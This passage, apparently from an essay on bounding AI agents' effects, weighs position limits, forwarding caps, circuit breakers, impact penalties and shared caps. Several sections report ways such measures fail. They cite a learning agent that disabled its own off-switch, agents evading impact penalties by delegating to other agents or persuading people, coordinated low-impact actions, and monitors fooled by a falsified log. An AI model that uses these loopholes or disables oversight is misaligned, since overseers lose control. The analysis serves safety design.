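Panda, Parida and colleagues (2025), in *Do Position Limits in Single Stock Derivatives Benefit Equity Markets?*, found that volatility and liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price) were both lower in those months than before, and that both fell further after the regulator restored the old trigger. If the tighter limit had calmed prices, lifting it should have made them more volatile again, so the course of the pandemic probably explains at least part of the change. An earlier study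 they cite suggests that the tighter limit may even have increased volatility. They also cite research for and against the claim that position limits prevent manipulation.

Traders who evade a position limit usually divide their holding among several accounts. American rules therefore apply the limit to the combined holdings of accounts under common ownership or control. A limit on AI agents would need the same provision, because one operator can run thousands of them.

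Regulators have not always measured the effects of their limits either. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz* objects that the CFTC raised some limits in its 2021 rule without assessing what the extra speculation would do.

The case for position limits is therefore strongest when the harm requires a large position, as cornering a market does. An agent with a few thousand dollars is far below such a limit, and the limit does not restrict what the agent posts.

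### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

In 2018, after false rumours on WhatsApp had led mobs in India to kill people, the company lowered the number of chats to which a user could forward a message at once from 256 to 20 in most countries and to five in India. It extended the limit of five to all countries in January 2019. In April 2020, it restricted messages that had already gone through a chain of five or more forwards, so that users could forward them to only one chat at a time.

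Unlike a cap on one account, a forwarding limit applies to everyone who passes the message on, so it lowers the reproduction number, *R*. The table shows what would happen if a limit cut *R* in half.

| *R* before | *R* after | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | The average chain shrinks from 5 acts to 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | A chain that could have kept growing now dies out, after 4 acts on average |
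| 6 | 3 | The first step with a million new acts is the 13th instead of the 8th |

The same limit can stop a moderately contagious message but only delay a highly contagious one.

WhatsApp said later in April 2020 that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70 per cent. This suggests that the stricter limit reduced long chains, but the figure is the company's own before-and-after comparison, and encryption makes it hard for outsiders to check. It also includes both true and false messages, and doesn't measure how many people came to believe something false. Users could get around the limit by forwarding a message to one chat after another, or by copying its text into a new message that WhatsApp wouldn't count as a forward, so some of the messages may have kept spreading in another form.

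Melo, Vieira and colleagues simulated the earlier limits in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), using data from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Indian data alone covered 5,839 groups and more than 360,000 users. A rumour started with one random user, and each person who saw it might forward it to at most 256, 20 or five groups, depending on the limit. The lower limits slowed the rumour about tenfold, or up to a hundredfold by the estimate in the paper's conclusion. But if people were very likely to share the rumour, it still reached the whole network quickly.

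This result comes partly from the main simulation's assumption that users never lose interest in a rumour. Melo and colleagues therefore also tested rumours with a limited life, under the five-group limit. A rumour that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds usually reached almost the entire network. Rumours with shorter lives reached fewer people, so delaying a rumour can prevent it from spreading further if people lose interest soon enough. Most people do seem to lose interest quickly, since 80 per cent of the real images that appeared in at least two groups lasted no more than two days. But in a simulation based on the real intervals between posts in India, a rumour reached 60 per cent of users within 200 minutes, even with the five-group limit.

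A delay also gives fact-checkers time to check a message, but that helps only if people who might forward it see the correction. Reis, Melo and colleagues found in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020) that users of public groups in Brazil and India kept sharing many false messages after fact-checkers had debunked them. The researchers proposed a way for WhatsApp to flag such messages without giving up encryption.

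Forwarding limits are the best example here of damping a system by limiting what everyone in it can do. They are a milder form of the rule in *WolfSociety* that let harmful messages travel only one step.

### Trading halts and the rush before them

A circuit breaker stops trading on an exchange once prices have moved by a set amount. The pause is meant to give buyers time to arrive and traders time to check a rumour. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, describe circuit breakers as the standard regulatory tool against runs in securities markets, but also as poorly understood.

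China introduced a circuit breaker for its share markets at the start of January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the main index moved by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7 per cent. MIT Sloan reports that prices fell far enough to trigger the first halt on two of the first four days. On both days the fall reached 7 per cent within minutes of reopening, and on 7 January the whole trading day lasted less than half an hour. The authorities then abolished the rule.

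The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry after the first halt. The American thresholds are further apart, at 7, 13 and 20 per cent. The market there reached the first on four days in March 2020, but never the second.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the two markets were responding to different news. In January 2016 the Chinese currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so shares might have fallen as far without a circuit breaker. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied prices and trading on the two days and judged the halts a failure, but two days provide very little evidence of the rule's effects.

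The theory gives a clearer reason for concern. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who know that a halt is possible. An investor who can trade at any time can hold a risky position and reduce it later. During a halt she can't, so she wants to hold less before it starts. Her sales push the price closer to the halt threshold, which gives other investors more reason to sell. In the model, volatility therefore rises sharply and trading surges as the market approaches the threshold. The paper's analysis of market data supports these predictions. Halts in the model can still leave investors better or worse off overall.

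This "magnet effect" can be large. Suppose the market is one percentage point above the threshold and moves at random, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points over the rest of the day. It has about a 21 per cent chance of reaching the threshold before the close. If fear of a halt raises the standard deviation to 1.2 points, the chance rises to about 40 per cent.

A published threshold also makes it easier to find moments when a small action can have a large effect. An agent usually has to guess how close a market is to a crash, but it can see how close the market is to a trading halt. Near the threshold, a small sale might be enough to stop trading for everyone, although a halt is usually much less harmful than a crash.

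Better design could reduce the magnet effect. In the theoretical model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the effect is weaker when a halt depends on market volatility instead of a fixed price. Very short pauses may also help. In the flash crash, prices began to recover just after a five-second pause, which traders had little chance to rush ahead of. The evidence on halts therefore gives some support to damping the system, but not to every method.

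### Deposit insurance and suspended withdrawals

Deposit insurance calms depositors without restricting what anyone may do, but in the United States it covers only up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. About 94 per cent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits by value were uninsured before the run on the bank in March 2023. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

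The outflows at other troubled banks also seem to have come from a few large depositors, as we would expect if insurance kept smaller ones calm. But companies with large balances also watch their banks more closely than households do and can move money faster, which could also explain the pattern.

Closing Silicon Valley Bank ended the run there but alarmed depositors elsewhere. Signature Bank in New York lost about a fifth of its deposits that day and failed on 12 March. The government then guaranteed all deposits at the two failed banks, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks emergency loans. Withdrawals slowed at most banks, but uninsured depositors at First Republic had no explicit guarantee. First Republic lost about $100 billion of deposits in the first quarter and failed on 1 May.

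These events support damping the whole system much more than capping individual actors. Guaranteeing deposits in advance would probably have prevented most of the withdrawals, while blocking any one post or withdrawal would not have. But the deposit insurer initially estimated that protecting the uninsured deposits at the two banks would cost about $16 billion, and depositors who can't lose money have no reason to avoid a reckless bank.

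After March 2023, depositors made more use of networks that divide a large deposit among many banks so that each part is below the insurance ceiling. This makes the insurance more effective by leaving less money uninsured, whereas splitting a holding weakens a position limit.

Suspending withdrawals, which prevents the run in Diamond's example, can backfire when investors expect it and fear losing access to their money. Under rules that took effect in 2016, some American money market funds, which many investors use much like bank accounts, could suspend withdrawals if their easily sold assets fell below 30 per cent of the total. In March 2020, frightened investors withdrew money faster from funds that were closer to that threshold, the same magnet effect as with share sales.

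The SEC abolished these suspensions in 2023. Funds used mainly by institutions, except those that hold government debt, must now charge a fee when a day's net withdrawals exceed 5 per cent of their assets, unless the cost of meeting the withdrawals is trivial. The fee makes investors who leave pay for the losses that their withdrawals would otherwise impose on those who stay. It also depends on what other investors do that day, so investors cannot see it coming as they could when a fund neared the 30 per cent line.

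## Proposals for bounding an AI agent's effects

Some limits that markets, banks and messaging apps already use would work on AI agents with little change. Researchers have also proposed limits specifically for agents. The table compares the main options.

| Proposal | What it limits | What its designers must know | How a large reaction can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cap | One agent's actions | How to count them | One permitted action may be enough |
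| Removing an ability | One type of action | Which actions are dangerous | Through the remaining actions |
| Impact penalty | The effects an agent expects to have | How people will respond | The agent may not foresee it |
| Varying cap | Actions, more strictly at dangerous times | How fragile the system is | The system may become fragile before the cap tightens |
| Shared cap | The actions of many copies together | Which agents belong together | One permitted action may be enough |
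| System-wide slowdown | Everybody's reactions | Where people will react | The reaction may move elsewhere |

### The case for plain caps

A broker or an email provider can enforce a plain cap by counting, without predicting how anyone will respond. The cap also stops direct harm, such as a faulty program that keeps placing orders. Of the other proposals, only removing an ability altogether is as easy to check.

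A cap also slows an agent that learns by experiment, because it limits how often the agent can try. Suppose one kind of post reaches 100 people once in 4,000 attempts and another once in 2,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an agent would have to publish about 94,000 posts of each kind. At 50 posts a day, that would take about ten years. However, the agent could learn faster by studying other people's posts, which don't count towards the cap.

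The weakness of a plain cap is still that one permitted action can push a system over its threshold.

### Taking the ability away

Another argument for acting in advance comes from Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper gives only their own views. They consider an agent that is able to do something irreversible, such as deleting a company's main database. They assume that the act takes no time at all, and that its frequency depends only on what the agent is able to do. If it happens at an average rate of *Λ* a year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

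1 − *e*^(−*ΛT*).

With *Λ* at 0.1, the chance that the agent deletes the database within a year is about 9.5 per cent, however many monitors watch the agent. A monitor can react only after the deletion, when it is too late. Removing the agent's ability to delete the database reduces *Λ*, and therefore the chance, to zero.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. If the act takes time, for example because a payment settles only the next day, a monitor may be able to stop it. Nagaraj and Lee accept this, but they count the delay as prevention because somebody has to build it in beforehand. Their simulations match the formula, but the simulations draw the time of the catastrophe independently of the monitors, so the monitors could not have made a difference. All the numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real market.

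The argument supports a cap on the size of an agent's orders, because a firm can't undo an oversized trade. It applies less clearly to a post, because the reaction takes minutes or days after publication. In that time a bank can deny a rumour, as the White House denied the tariff story, or an exchange can halt trading. Monitoring can therefore help when people can respond before the reaction does lasting damage. But adding monitors achieves little if they all make the same mistakes. For example, five monitors that read the same log would all miss a problem if someone falsified the log to hide it.

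### Penalties for having an effect

Instead of limiting an agent's actions, its designers could give it a reason to avoid large effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest that an agent should maximise

*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* is its score for the task, *R* is a measure of its impact on the world, and *μ* determines how much the impact counts. They put a ceiling on *u* so that a huge gain can't outweigh a huge impact.

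To define *R*, the designers choose a very large number of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent estimates how likely each combination of these facts is if it was switched on, and how likely if it was not. In one version, *R* is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any combination.

Suppose the only fact is whether a particular bank suffers a run, a post is worth 1 to the agent, and *μ* is 20. In an earlier example, a rumour raised the chance of a run from 1 to 1.6 per cent at a safe bank and from 50 to 62 per cent at a fragile one. The agent would post the rumour about the safe bank, where the penalty is 20 × 0.006 = 0.12, but not the one about the fragile bank, where it is 20 × 0.12 = 2.4, whereas a plain cap would treat the two posts alike.

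The formula works less well with billions of facts, because any exact combination of them is so unlikely that the largest difference could be tiny even if the post caused a run.

The agent also has to know which bank is fragile. If it mistakes the fragile bank for the safe one, it calculates a penalty of 0.12 and posts. Armstrong and Levinstein accept some such accidents. In their example, an AI gives an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which helps change his vote and so decides an election. They argue this should not count as high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election. By the same reasoning, a post that unpredictably starts a run on a fragile bank would also count as low impact.

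An impact penalty is therefore most useful with an agent that can tell when its actions will have large effects, provided that it estimates those effects honestly, while a rate cap is most useful with an agent that can't tell. Using both could partly make up for the weaknesses of each.

Choosing *μ* is also difficult. Designers could start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. They also consider exempting the content of the agent's message from the penalty, but acknowledge that the message could still be dangerous. For an agent whose job is to post, this would exempt the content of its posts, which is what people react to.

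### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid having to list the facts that matter. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action if it changes how well the agent could achieve other goals. Breaking a vase, for example, affects every goal that involves the vase. The agent's reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* becomes

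*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × [sum of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|] / [sum of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)].

*R* is now the ordinary reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing, *Q*ᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect if it pursued goal *i* from then on, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The other goals can be random. The penalty counts increases in *Q*ᵢ as well as decreases, partly so that the agent has no incentive to avoid being switched off.

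Suppose the shopkeeper's agent has two other goals, restocking the shop and answering customers. If it stays silent, there is a 50 per cent chance of a run on her bank, and its expected scores are 10 for restocking and 30 for answering customers. If it posts, the chance of a run rises to 62 per cent. A run would make restocking impossible, so that score falls to 7.6. With *λ* at 0.67, the default value in the paper's tests, the penalty is

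0.67 × 2.4 / 40 ≈ 0.04.

The agent therefore posts if it expects a reward of more than 0.04. If the shopkeeper uses a different bank, the penalty may be zero even though the depositors lose just as much, because the formula measures only what the agent could still achieve. The designers could add the goal of keeping the bank open, but they would have to foresee that danger, and the agent would need a model of the depositors.

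Turner and colleagues tested their method in five small grid worlds, where an agent might push a crate into a corner or bump into a person on its way to a goal. The full method achieved the best possible outcome in all five, while an ordinary agent did so in two. But the successful agent planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of its world, and nobody has a perfect model of a bank's depositors. A version that learned without a model disabled its own off-switch, because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. In the paper's simplified example, this comparison gives a penalty of 1 before scaling, when it should be about 250.

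### The butterfly effect

Designers could also define impact as the distance between what happens if the agent acts and what would have happened otherwise. Arbital's *Low impact* explains why this can fail in a chaotic system such as the weather, where even a tiny movement of air can eventually alter conditions on the other side of the world. A harmless post and one that starts a run could then both receive the maximum penalty. If every option receives the same penalty, the ranking of options doesn't change, and the agent behaves as if there were no penalty.

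One remedy, recommended in *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), is to count only the effects that the agent can predict. An objection raised on Arbital is that this rule might allow an agent to release a poison as long as nobody knows who will be hurt. Measuring broader outcomes partly answers the objection, because an agent may be able to predict that more banks will fail even if it can't predict which ones.

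Someone still has to decide which outcomes matter. Naiff and Goel cite an example in which an AI's actions slightly alter the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by mass moved, this would be a larger effect than killing everyone on Earth. They also describe a loophole in penalties that cover only an agent's own abilities, like the one in attainable utility preservation. The agent could create another agent, or persuade a person, to do what it would be penalized for doing itself.

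Two agents can also each conclude that they have almost no impact. If each would post a rumour if the other didn't, neither can prevent the run by staying silent, so each calculates a penalty close to zero. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to what the others do, for example by having it calculate its impact as if they were switched off. This works when either post would be enough to cause a run, but not when a run needs both, because each agent then counts only the effect of its own post, which is harmless by itself. Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar arrangement to produce a large effect on purpose. Two AIs each supply one coordinate for a laser that deflects an asteroid, and each has a low impact by its own calculation.

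### Caps that vary

An agent's budget cap could depend on how well it performs in safety tests. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes testing whether an agent keeps to its instructions, rejects invented facts and responds appropriately in ethical dilemmas. The weakest result determines the cap, so an agent that qualifies for tier 4 on two tests but only tier 1 on the third gets the tier 1 cap. Its scores decline over time until it takes the tests again. It can delegate a task only to an agent that itself qualifies for that task.

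Baxi argues that general measures of ability are no substitute for such tests, partly because a model's size had almost no correlation (0.08) with its resistance to invented facts. But that figure comes from only nine models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

Baxi also proves that the penalties an agent could owe under its contracts never exceed its budget, because the rules forbid any contract that would take the total above it. The proof does not cover other people's losses, so an agent might owe $100 for a post that costs depositors millions. The tests examine the agent rather than the bank, so an agent that passes them all could still start a run with a true statement. A public certificate of reliability might even increase the reaction to its posts, just as other traders copied the well-informed trader in Corsetti and colleagues' model.

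A cap could instead depend on the state of the system. To keep other people's response to an agent's trades below $10,000 a day, the cap would have to be $10,000 divided by the gain. But in the earlier example of a market close to a tipping point, 100 days of data were consistent with any gain from about 5 to nearly 80, so the right cap could be from about $125 to $2,000. A cautious regulator would choose $125, and even that could be too high if the market became more fragile overnight.

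The cap also has to depend on the right measure. In the flash crash, a limit based on the number of waiting buyers would have been safer than one based on trading volume.

A post can't be made smaller in the same way, but a website could delay agents' posts about banks by an hour at dangerous times. If depositors noticed that the delay applied to only one bank, they would have a new reason to withdraw their money, much as investors rush to sell before a trading halt.

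### Ten thousand copies of one agent

A cap on each agent does little to limit their total effect if an operator can run thousands of copies. The table is for copies that may each spend $200 and post 50 times a day, assuming their posts spread as often as the average link in Goel and colleagues' Twitter data.

| | One agent | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Most they can spend in a day | $200 | $2 million |
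| Most posts in a day | 50 | 500,000 |
| Average wait for a cascade of 1,000 people | 5.5 years | 5 hours |
| Average wait for a one-in-a-million hit | 55 years | 2 days |

Every copy obeys its cap. The copies could also pool their results and finish the ten-year comparison of two kinds of post in about nine hours. A shared cap of 50 posts a day would restore the figures for one agent, but each copy could then post only once every 200 days.

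Copies of the same model may also act at the same moment. Suppose each of 10,000 copies has a 1 per cent chance of selling $200 of shares on any given day. If they decide independently, about 100 of them sell each day, and the total is about $20,000 and almost never exceeds $28,000. If they all follow the same reasoning from the same news, they sell nothing on 99 days out of 100 and $2 million on the other. The average is still $20,000 a day, but the worst day is 100 times that. Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about agents that share a model. In their simulation, the average harm per agent in the worst 5 per cent of cases stayed at about four times the overall average, even with 2,048 agents.

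A shared cap is simplest when one operator controls all the copies, because the cap can then work like a position limit. But if the copies belong to thousands of unconnected customers, as they may, only the model's developer or the website could count all their actions. The shopkeeper's agent might then be unable to post because other customers' agents have used up the day's allowance.

### Slowing the whole system

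*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety research has concentrated on individual AI systems, although groups of agents can do things that none of their members can do alone. It proposes that agents deal with one another in markets separated from the open internet and real financial systems. Complete separation would protect depositors, because they would never see the agents' posts. But it would also make the shopkeeper's agent useless to her, since its posts couldn't reach her customers.

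Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people check AI agents' outputs before they affect the outside world. If 10,000 agents each post 50 times a day and each check takes 30 seconds, checking every post would require about 520 people working eight hours a day. The checkers would also have to judge how strangers will react to each post.

The proposal has four layers of protection: the market's design, the safety of each agent, monitoring and regulation. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the layers would be robust together if their failures were largely unrelated. If each layer missed one danger in ten, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. But a post about a bank might get past every layer because it is accurate and seems harmless. If all the failures coincided like this, one danger in ten would get through.

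The operator of a market could also slow trading gradually as selling increases. Consider again the market in which each dollar of selling leads to another $1.10 the next day and an agent may sell $1,000 a day, so that selling has no upper limit. Now suppose the operator accepts only a share

1 / (1 + *x*/10,000)

of other people's orders, where *x* is the previous day's selling in dollars. Selling then never exceeds about $4,300 a day. At that level, the operator rejects about 30 per cent of the orders, so each dollar of selling leads to only 77 cents more.

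The slowdown bounds the outcome, which the agent's own cap could not do, but only if people don't resubmit rejected orders or sell elsewhere. It has no fixed threshold for investors to sell ahead of, although they may still hurry to sell before it tightens.

Operators can also divide agents into separate groups. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if each affected agent passes a fault to two others on average, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80 per cent of the agents. With 16 separate groups, a fault that starts in one place reaches at most 5 per cent. But agents in different groups must not be able to communicate. Suppose an affected agent passes the fault to an average of 0.8 others through shared software and persuades an average of 0.4 others to take the same harmful action. An outbreak that spread by only one of these routes would die out, but together they give an *R* of 1.2, and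 an outbreak can reach nearly a third of the agents. This assumes that persuaded agents can pass the fault on by both routes.

### What financial authorities have said

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It was also concerned that firms using similar models might take similar positions. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from the major economies, published a report that October on how authorities can monitor the use of AI in finance. One of the board's main concerns was that many firms depend on a few suppliers.

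Limits on individual agents would do little about shared models or shared suppliers. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that authorities should limit dependence on any single model before a crisis, because monitoring alone can't remove the risk. Their recommendation is not official Federal Reserve policy. Authorities would still need monitoring to carry it out, because a regulator who doesn't know how many firms' agents run on the same model can't limit that number or set a shared cap for those agents.
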